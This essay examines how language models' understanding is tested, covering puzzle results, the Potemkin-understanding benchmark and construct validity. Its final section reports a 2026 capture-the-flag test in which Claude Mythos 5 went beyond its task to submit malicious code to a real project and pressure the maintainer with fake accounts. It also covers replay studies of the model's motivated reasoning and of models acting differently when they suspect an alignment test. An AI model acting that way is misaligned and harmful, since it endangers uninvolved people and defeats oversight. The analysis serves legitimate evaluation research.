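Yet AI systems have since solved problems far harder than any of these puzzles. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In December, an Anthropic model found a five-page counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question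 about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, according to "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026).

These proofs refute the broad conclusion that Shojaee and colleagues drew in 2025. The models could not have copied the solutions from training data, because the solutions did not exist yet. Models of this kind can therefore solve new problems that take long chains of reasoning. If there was a fundamental barrier, it was not where Shojaee and colleagues suspected.

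The proofs do not refute the measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with eight disks, and a newer model may still make mistakes when it has to write out thousands of moves without help. One wrong step can ruin a proof or a list of moves, but mathematicians and AI systems can check and repair a proof before anyone counts it as an answer. The models in *The Illusion of Thinking* had to get every move right in a single answer, with no simulator to identify their mistakes. To learn how much of the remaining collapse comes from this restriction, a tester could give a current model the same solvable puzzles with and without a simulator that reports illegal moves.

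## Definitions and use: the test for Potemkin understanding

In the puzzle experiments, some models had the right strategy in the prompt and still made mistakes carrying it out. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar gap between knowing a concept's definition and using the concept. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them. In the paper's first example, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to write text with that scheme, it chooses words that don't rhyme, though it seems to recognise this when asked about the result.

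### What an exam assumes

An exam covers only a few of the questions one could ask about a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a few questions are enough to test people because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every example wrong in the same way, so a question or two will reveal the mistake. Developers give language models the same exams. But a model might misunderstand a concept in a way that no person does, and the exam might not reveal it.

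To make this precise, let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, including definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that assigns 1 to each text in X that it treats as valid and 0 to each of the others. Call the correct interpretation f*, the set of human interpretations H and the set of model interpretations M. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts that only a person with the correct interpretation gets entirely right:

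if f is in H and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A model has potemkin understanding if it gets every text in a keystone set right but gets at least one other text wrong (f ≠ f*). Each text it gets wrong is a potemkin.

Suppose people interpret "haiku" in only three ways. The table compares them with an imaginary model.

| Interpretation | "A haiku has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | A 5-7-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem | A 3-3-3 poem |
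|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person who believes in 5-8-5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person who accepts any three short lines | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only people with the correct interpretation accept the definition, so it is a keystone set by itself. The 5-7-5 poem is not a keystone set, because people who think any three short lines make a haiku also accept it. The model accepts the definition, so an examiner who asked only about that would conclude that it understands the concept. But the model also wrongly accepts the 5-8-5 poem as a haiku, which makes that poem a potemkin.

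Mancoridis and colleagues state that keystone sets are valid tests for models if M = H, but it is enough for every model interpretation to also be a human one (M ⊆ H). If a model with interpretation f passes the keystone set, then f = f*, because f is in H and f* is the only member of H that passes. Equality would also require every human mistake to occur in some model, which the test doesn't need. For example, an exam on haikus is no worse for models if none of them makes the human mistake of using a 5-8-5 syllable pattern.

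Even M ⊆ H is a stronger condition than a particular exam needs to be valid for models. The 5-8-5 poem is also a keystone set by itself, since only people with the correct interpretation reject it, and the imaginary model fails on it. So an exam can correctly fail a model whose misunderstanding no person shares. An exam is invalid for models only if its questions fail to detect a misunderstanding that some model has.

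The framework also does not distinguish a slip in performance from a lack of competence. A person who knows exactly what a haiku is but miscounts the syllables of one poem has an interpretation that differs from f*, and so does not count as understanding haikus. This matters because several concepts in the experiments require counting syllables or comparing sounds, which is hard for a model that receives text in chunks.

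### Thirty-two concepts

The benchmark covers 12 literary techniques, such as haiku and slant rhyme, nine concepts from game theory, such as Pareto optimality, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models in four steps:

1. Definition. The model defines the concept, and the researchers judge the definition. This serves as the keystone set.
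2. Classification. The model decides whether an example is an instance of the concept. The researchers wrote some of the literary examples and took others from recent poetry competitions. Economics PhD students wrote the ones for game theory. For the biases, the models read 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists had judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the majority decided.
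3. Generation. The model produces an example under extra conditions. It might have to write an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and the word "gravity", or a game in which every payoff is different.
4. Editing. The model changes an example so that it becomes, or stops being, an instance of the concept. For instance, it completes a haiku with a missing part, or adds a line to a Reddit post to remove a bias.

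The models gave correct definitions in 211 of 224 cases (94.2%). The table shows the "potemkin rates", which cover only concepts that the model had defined correctly.

| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
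| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The columns use different scales. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no classification questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate to make 1 correspond to guessing. The models therefore misclassified about 27.5% of the examples, not 55%. The figures for generation and editing are ordinary error rates.

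Doubling the error rate makes sense if a model either knows the answer or guesses. If it knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its error rate is (1 − k)/2, and twice that is the share it doesn't know. But the paper also describes the potemkin rate as the percentage of questions answered incorrectly, and a reader who interprets 0.55 that way will think the models made twice as many errors as they did.

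One online critic made the opposite mistake and halved all three columns, but the detailed results show that the generation rates were not doubled. DeepSeek-V3's rate for generating game theory examples is 0.78, which is seven failures in nine tasks. If the researchers had doubled that rate, the original count would have been three and a half failures, which is impossible.

### How many of the failures concern the concept?

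Some of the failures are probably weak evidence about whether a model understands the concept. Psychologists found no mistakes when Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated examples of psychological biases or edited posts to add or remove them, yet it disagreed with the majority label on about 31% of the Reddit classifications. A model that can produce a bias on request seems to know what the bias is. It may be bad at recognising one in a long, messy post, or the posts may be open to interpretation. Comparing each psychologist's labels with the others' would show how often experts disagree on the same posts.

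In game theory, Gemini 2.0 Flash misclassified only 18% of the examples but failed every generation task. An automatic checker graded the generated games, and a game could fail for breaking one of the extra conditions. At least one condition was impossible to meet as printed. It required every number in a symmetric game's payoff table to be different, even across the two players. But both players in a symmetric game get the same payoff whenever they choose the same action, so some numbers must repeat. This error affected at most seven of the 224 generation tasks, one per model, but it is the same kind of mistake as including unsolvable River Crossing puzzles.

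A more basic objection is that people can also recite definitions they can't apply, as students do when they memorise for an exam. In that case, definitions are not keystone sets even for people, and a model that defines a concept but misuses it does not have potemkin understanding as the paper defines it. The models still misused the concepts, but the claim that no person would give the same combination of right and wrong answers lacks support.

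To support that claim, the researchers needed to give people the same tasks, but they did not. They reply that the tasks are not too hard for people, and give examples of mistakes that they say a person who understood the concept would not make. That may well be true of some of the mistakes, but the researchers chose them to make this point. The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* nevertheless repeats the claim, describing failures "that no human who can give the definition would" make.

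Mancoridis and colleagues also consider the objection that one definition is too short an exam. They simulated longer exams, in which a model had to define the concept and classify several examples correctly, and then measured how well it did on ten more examples. The longer exams predicted success only slightly better. One would expect this if the models make scattered errors, rather than either grasping a concept or not, because a run of correct answers then reveals little about the next one. The ten further examples are also a demanding standard, since a model that gets each one right 72.5% of the time, independently, gets all ten right only 4% of the time.

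Asking for a definition is an especially weak test of a model because definitions are common in training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports a related effect in GPT-4, which decoded a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. A textbook definition of a haiku is much more likely text than a new haiku about a topic the tester has just chosen. A fairer comparison would use concepts that the testers invented, which the model would have to define from examples.

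A model that can write a definition may not even recognise a correct one. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, gave five models 4,618 definitions from an international standard, along with a falsified version of each. Most models detected the false definitions well but also rejected many real ones, sometimes for invented reasons. Claude Opus 4.6, the exception, often noticed a problem but accepted the definition anyway. The researchers had expected the models to accept nearly all the real definitions and miss many of the false ones.

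The test itself may have caused some of the rejections. The published prompt has a slot for the definition but no separate one for the term. If the term was missing, the models had little basis for judging whether a phrase like "variable used to define the structure of a neural network" was a correct definition. Some of the false versions were also easy to spot from their odd wording, such as "a domain of aspects".

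### Do models agree with themselves?

A model might misuse a concept because it has a consistent but wrong idea of it, or because its ideas about it conflict. To tell these causes apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a separate request, they asked the model whether each of its texts was an instance. The requirement that the two answers agree is a metamorphic relation.

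They also built an automated test that needs no hand-made examples:

1. Give the model a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Continue only if it answers correctly.
2. Have it write five new questions about the same concept and answer them.
3. Have it add a subtle error to each answer.
4. In a separate request, have it grade the answers as correct or incorrect. Count a failure whenever it rejects an original answer or accepts an altered one.

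The table shows both scores, doubled so that 1 again corresponds to guessing.

| Model | Incoherence | Automated test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| o1-mini | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Overall | 0.22 | 0.62 |

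Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models misuse concepts partly because their internal representations of those concepts are incoherent. That fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which contradicted themselves about 30% of the time. In game theory, Claude did so 52% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. But DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only 2% of the time and still failed 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks. Either it consistently misunderstood the concepts or the tasks were harder than its own examples, since a model asked for any instance of a concept can choose an obvious one.

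### Is 0.62 a lower bound?

The paper describes the automated score as a lower bound on the potemkin rate. If the model grades its own answer as incorrect, then either the answer or the grade was wrong, and either error counts as misunderstanding. The true rate can be higher, because a model may also grade a wrong answer as correct.

In the example the paper prints, Claude wrote a question about two people, one whose father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It answered that they are third cousins, which is right because they share great-great-grandparents, but it failed to endorse this answer when grading it.

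The argument does not carry over to the published score. Let a be the share of original answers that the model rejects, and b the share of altered answers that it accepts. If there are equally many of each, the doubled score is

2 × (a + b)/2 = a + b.

This sum can count the same question twice. Suppose a model rejects its original answers to 30 of 100 questions and accepts the altered answers to 32, including the same 30. Its score is 0.62, but only 32 questions show any disagreement. In general, the share of questions with at least one disagreement lies between (a + b)/2 and a + b, so a score of 0.62 means a share between 0.31 and 0.62.

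Even 0.31 is a lower bound only on disagreements, some of which may not reflect misunderstanding. The grading prompt requires the model to accept an answer only if everything in it is correct, including the reasoning, so the model may reject a right answer because of a small slip. A question that the model wrote badly may have no clear answer. An altered answer may still be correct, and the model is then right to accept it. People who understand a subject also overlook subtle errors when they proofread.

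The altered answers probably explain some of the highest scores. A model that accepts everything has a = 0 and b = 1, so it scores 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.86, although it agreed with itself about 95% of the time when it judged its own examples. It may have been poor at noticing subtle errors or at introducing them. Publishing a and b separately would help distinguish these cases.

### Newer models

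There seems to be no published repeat of the 32-concept benchmark on models from 2026. The closest experiment is by Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, who applied the same idea to ARC, a set of puzzles about coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Normally, a model passes by applying the rule to one new grid. Beger and colleagues added five tasks:

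- write a program that carries out the rule
- decide which of five pairs of grids follow the rule
- create a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- given the second grid, find a possible first one.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of 400 ordinary puzzles. Kimi K2.5 solved 63.4% and MiniMax M2.5 solved 72.9%. When a model had to pass all five added tasks for a puzzle, the five models' scores fell to between 21% and 58%. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made, scores by this standard were only 1% to 8%.

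As in Humanity's First Exam, part of the drop comes from requiring several successes instead of one. Beger and colleagues therefore also report the score each model would get if its results on the five tasks were independent.

They also found that models often contradicted their own rule in other tasks, even after writing a correct program for it. The stricter standard can't explain this result, which is better evidence of a gap between definition and use than the original benchmark provides. A program states the rule exactly, a computer can check it on many grids, and the model has to work the rule out instead of recalling it from a textbook.

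The contradictions may still be slips in applying a rule that the model knows. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 of the ordinary puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both sets. If passing meant understanding, it would have understood about 40 puzzles in each run that it didn't understand in the other. The researchers mostly used low reasoning settings, which may have made slips more common. They also have no human scores for the five tasks. For each new puzzle, they checked only that at least one colleague other than its author could solve it in the ordinary way.

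Models can also fail to use what they recognise about other people. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares questions about a character's state of mind with questions that require applying this knowledge to the character's behaviour. On one benchmark, SimpleToM, a Llama model got 99.4% of the first kind right and 27.5% of the second. Across models, the gap on SimpleToM ranged from 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points, but it was at most 8.5 points on another benchmark. On a third, a Qwen model did better on the second kind of question than on the first. Extra help closed part of the gap, which could mean that the model already had the knowledge or that the help supplied it. The gap can also have serious consequences. In a July 2026 security test, a model attacked a real software project although it often called such attacks harmful when asked separately.

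### From answers to a concept

All these experiments raise the question of what justifies concluding from a model's answers that it has a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that a model that correctly answers 95% of a random sample of exam questions should correctly answer about 95% of another sample from the same exam, and that this inference needs no special assumption. Concluding that the model can use the concept elsewhere requires a reason to expect success on the exam to go with success in other uses. When we judge people, that reason comes from long experience with other people.

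Psychologists have debated similar questions for decades under the name construct validity. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of it:

- The causal account, which Denny Borsboom defended in 2004, requires that the ability exists and that differences in it cause the differences in scores.
- The inferential account, from Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, asks whether the evidence supports the particular conclusion that someone wants to draw from a score.
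- The nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955, defines an ability by its expected relations to other abilities and to observable behaviour. A test is valid if its scores show those relations.

Freiesleben rejects the causal account for language models because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning or morality as an internal attribute. Research on models' internals has mostly explained narrow behaviours such as addition. The objection is a good one for reasoning, but weaker for the concepts that behavioural tests usually target. For example, researchers edited a network's internal vectors so that it treated the lawyer instead of the doctor as clever. This came close to showing that the network represents who is clever and that this representation causes its answers.

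The keystone argument belongs with the inferential account, since it concerns what has to be true before an exam score justifies a conclusion about a model. Freiesleben objects that this account offers little help in deciding what the ability is. The keystone argument has the same weakness because it takes the correct interpretation, f*, as given. That is reasonable for haikus, but for the sunk cost fallacy in a Reddit post, f* depends on the judgment of two out of three psychologists.

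Freiesleben favours the nomological account. Researchers should first write down how the ability being tested relates to simpler tasks and to other abilities, starting from a well-tested theory of human abilities. Then they should build tests for the simple tasks, combine them, and check whether the scores are related as the theory predicts. The theory may not fit language models, but using it keeps words like "reasoning" close to their everyday meaning.

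The potemkin benchmark does poorly by this standard. Its three tests of use should rank models in roughly the same order, but DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest failure rate in classification and tied for the highest in editing. Seven models are too few to establish much, but this discrepancy is a reason to doubt that the tests measure one ability.

When scores and theory conflict, the test, the theory or both may be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first, because the design of benchmarks for language models is still immature. That is sensible here, given the impossible condition and the disputed Reddit posts. But blaming the test should lead to a prediction. For example, if the Reddit labels are at fault, individual psychologists should disagree with the majority about as often as the models do.

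Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that checking the relations between scores is harder for models than for people. Two mathematics tests should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either does with a history test. Otherwise there is no evidence of a separate mathematical ability. But larger models do better at almost everything, so nearly all scores correlate. In an earlier analysis of 591 models, one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. Kearns argues that such factors are often stand-ins for model size.

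Suppose two tests correlate at 0.6 with each other and at 0.75 with model size. The correlation that remains after allowing for size is

(0.6 − 0.75²) / (1 − 0.75²) ≈ 0.09,

so the tests have almost nothing in common besides size. Kearns's statistical model therefore lets size influence a few underlying abilities, and lets these abilities influence the scores, with some measurement error. On a large public collection of results, it fitted better than a standard psychological model that ignores size. It also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than a model that ignores measurement error. Even so, a method that compares many language models can show that a test measures something real, but not whether one model has a particular concept.

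A correct definition is good evidence of understanding only if models that define a concept correctly use it better than models that don't. The potemkin benchmark can hardly test this, because only 13 of the 224 definitions the models gave were wrong, and the published failure rates leave those cases out. A better test would include concepts that about half the models define wrongly, and would give the same tasks to people.

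## A security incident: replaying it to find out why the model attacked

In the July 2026 security test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, although it often called such attacks harmful. The concept at issue is that an agent must not harm real people who have nothing to do with its task. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that ran the test, later replayed the incident in simulation to find out why the model attacked.

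### What happened in the test

The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 runs. In ten of them, a model took actions on the live internet that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

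In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Flaws in the test were partly to blame. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the exercise appear to have no permitted solution, and the instructions did not specifically rule out deceiving people online. But UK AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs that had the necessary instructions. The faulty prompt can explain why the model looked for another route, but not why it chose one that targeted a stranger.

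### Three explanations

Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It may therefore not have known that the maintainer was real. It may also have known this but not seen the act as harmful, or have known that the maintainer was real and the act was harmful, and gone ahead anyway. These explanations predict different results if testers tell the model the truth about the maintainer.

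| Explanation | Behaviour once told that the maintainer is real | Answer when asked if the attack would harm a real person |
|---|---|---|
| It did not know the target was real | Stops | "Yes", once told |
| It did not see the act as harmful | Continues | "No" |
| It knew both and went ahead | Continues | "Yes" |

### The replays

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces the replays, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes them in detail. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks the software periodically replaces the record of the model's earlier work with a summary. The replays use this summary because editing it changes the information the model has while leaving the rest of the task the same.

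1. Take the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and replace misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones.
2. Add up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer is a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet connection is live.
3. Let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another language model, with no internet access, makes up the results of its actions, so nothing real happens.
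4. Separately, give the model the same summary and ask whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it is within the scope of the exercise.

For each model, Järviniemi and colleagues ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16, for a total of 225. They counted an attack as continued if the model completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer.

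Once it had about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. A model with a true attack rate of 89% would do that only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably above 89%.

The researchers then added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack. The model still attacked in three of 25 runs. The sample is small, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the instruction clearly reduced the attacks, which the 16 pieces of information had not done, even though one of them already excluded the maintainer from the authorised targets. Mythos 5 seems to have needed a direct prohibition. That is a poor substitute for understanding the concept, because nobody can list every stranger a model should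 leave alone.

These results are strong evidence against simple ignorance. They are consistent with Mythos 5 knowing both facts and attacking anyway, but asking about harm also draws attention to it, so a model that answers correctly may not have considered harm while attacking. Across the models that attacked in the replays, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Models may have considered harm in more runs than that, because they do not write down everything that influences them. Asking a model about harm and then letting it continue in the same conversation could help separate disregard from inattention. If it stopped attacking, it probably had not been considering the harm before the question.

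The replays also begin in the middle of an attack, and the corrected summary still contained the model's plan for continuing it. They therefore test whether a model will stop an attack, which may be harder than not starting one. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that recognising harm early made attacks less common, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. Even the models that stopped in the replays typically did not undo their earlier actions against the maintainer.

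### Bad reasons for a convenient conclusion

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches a conclusion because it lets the model continue the task. When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often said no and gave poor reasons. Its most common reason was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, so the maintainer had to be an AI agent planted by the testers, but many human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 also argued that no proper exercise would send it to attack an outsider, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. This argument is circular because it assumes the exercise called for the attack.

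The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid reason and found that Mythos 5 gave more of them per answer than any other model. This comparison is weaker than it looks because every reason on the list supports the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, so a model that correctly answers "real" is unlikely to give one. The count therefore partly measures how often each model got the answer wrong.

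How the answers changed during an attack is better evidence. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers repeated their questions after every turn. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 more often answered that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help it finish the task. Claude Opus 5 then assessed the new information in each run, without seeing Mythos 5's reasoning. In 18 runs, it judged that the information counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged the information neutral in six runs and supportive of a link in one. If Mythos 5's false belief had come from the evidence, it should have weakened, but it grew stronger.

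An alternative explanation is that Mythos 5 noticed that the replay was artificial. Only 9% of the runs contained written reasoning about the possibility that results were simulated, so this is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

### Other models

Like Mythos 5, five other models frequently continued the attack in conditions where they said it would harm a real person: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 never did. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

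To find out how often models would start such an attack, the researchers wrote 100 other simulated exercises. Each began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the exercise by permitted means. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code (%) | Main reason for not doing so |
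|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0 | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

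Even if repeated runs of the same exercise added no information, the standard error of Mythos 5's rate would be only about five percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain its lead.

GPT-5.5's score of zero is weak evidence that it applies the concept, because it mostly held back when it expected the attack to be impractical. A more capable model with the same attitude might go ahead. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low, since it ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never got as far as delivering an attack here, but they frequently continued the one in the replays. The difference is partly because preparations counted as continued attacks in the replays, but a good score in one situation evidently does not guarantee good behaviour in the other.

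### Models that suspect a test

The newer Claude models look far better than Mythos 5 in this table. However, they also much more often raised the possibility that the exercise was a test of their alignment (whether they act as intended and respect limits). Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. A model that holds back because it suspects such a test might behave differently otherwise.

Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects a test of its alignment and attacks 60% of the time otherwise. If it suspects one in 98% of runs, its measured attack rate will be

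(1 − 0.98) × 60% = 1.2%.

This imaginary model is no safer than Mythos 5 when it suspects nothing, yet it scores about the same as Opus 5. But suspicion could explain the whole improvement only if it occurred in nearly every run. If it occurred in half of them, the rate would still be 30%.

A model's written reasoning does not reliably show how often it suspected a test. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment in 45% of its answers, but it had brought this up in only 2% of the runs. It may have had many suspicions that it didn't write down, or the question may have prompted the idea. Comparing only the runs without written suspicion would therefore not rule out an effect of suspicion on the attack rate. A better approach would be to vary the realism of the same exercise and see whether the attack rate changes.

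A model may also suspect that its surroundings are fake without suspecting that anyone is testing its alignment. This could raise the attack rate, because attacking an imaginary person does no harm. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its attack rate of 32% may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main replay results.

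They still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model says that nothing is real. Mythos 5 said that a real person was not real. OpenAI has reported that a model showed signs of thinking it was in a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic from actual use.

### Anthropic's assessments

Anthropic had already studied similar cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It later withdrew that interpretation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims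 about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

Three of the models went wrong in different ways:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the attack rate dropped significantly.
- An internal research model examined its surroundings at length and wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it discovered the mistake, but in most reruns it kept attacking.
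- Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation. Clearer signs of reality made it acknowledge possible harm more often without much changing what it did, and only unambiguous evidence made it stand down.

The Opus 4.7 case adds a fourth explanation to the three in the table. A model can know that a target is real and believe that it has permission to attack it. For Mythos 5, Anthropic diagnosed biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. As a good control for biased reasoning, one experiment showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual actions without the rest of the transcript. The copies were much more likely to see these results as signs of a real system, so the model could interpret the evidence better when it was not pursuing the task.

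Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October, the same day as UK AISI's analysis. Anthropic counted nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs as having affected real people or organisations. It called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic considered the case about as serious as Mythos 5's earlier incident, although the model had tried permitted methods first.

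The two organisations agree that Mythos 5 was the worst of the models they compared, that its reasoning favoured whatever let it continue, and that newer Claude models attack less. Unambiguous evidence was enough to stop Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replays, but 16 clarifications were not enough in UK AISI's. These results may not conflict, because a clarification in a summary that also contains a plan of attack is weaker than direct evidence.

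Anthropic and UK AISI also measured very different amounts of improvement. In September, Anthropic gave the models an exercise that they could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with 1% and 0.3% in UK AISI's exercises, and did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Both organisations rank the models the same way, but how much safer the newer ones are depends heavily on the exercise.

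Anthropic and UK AISI disagree mainly about what caused the improvement. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic's October assessment names better alignment training as a possible factor, whereas UK AISI cannot tell whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested. Anthropic has some evidence that outsiders could not have collected. In September, it reported that adding alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. That supports Anthropic's view of the reasoning, but it does not show that the same training caused the drop in attacks.

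They also differ on where the biased reasoning came from. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may reward models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, though they call their evidence indirect. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training records, but it did not become more common as training went on, which counts against a direct reward for it. Anthropic is assessing its own product, and UK AISI lacks access to the training process. Both have arranged for METR to review their incidents independently.
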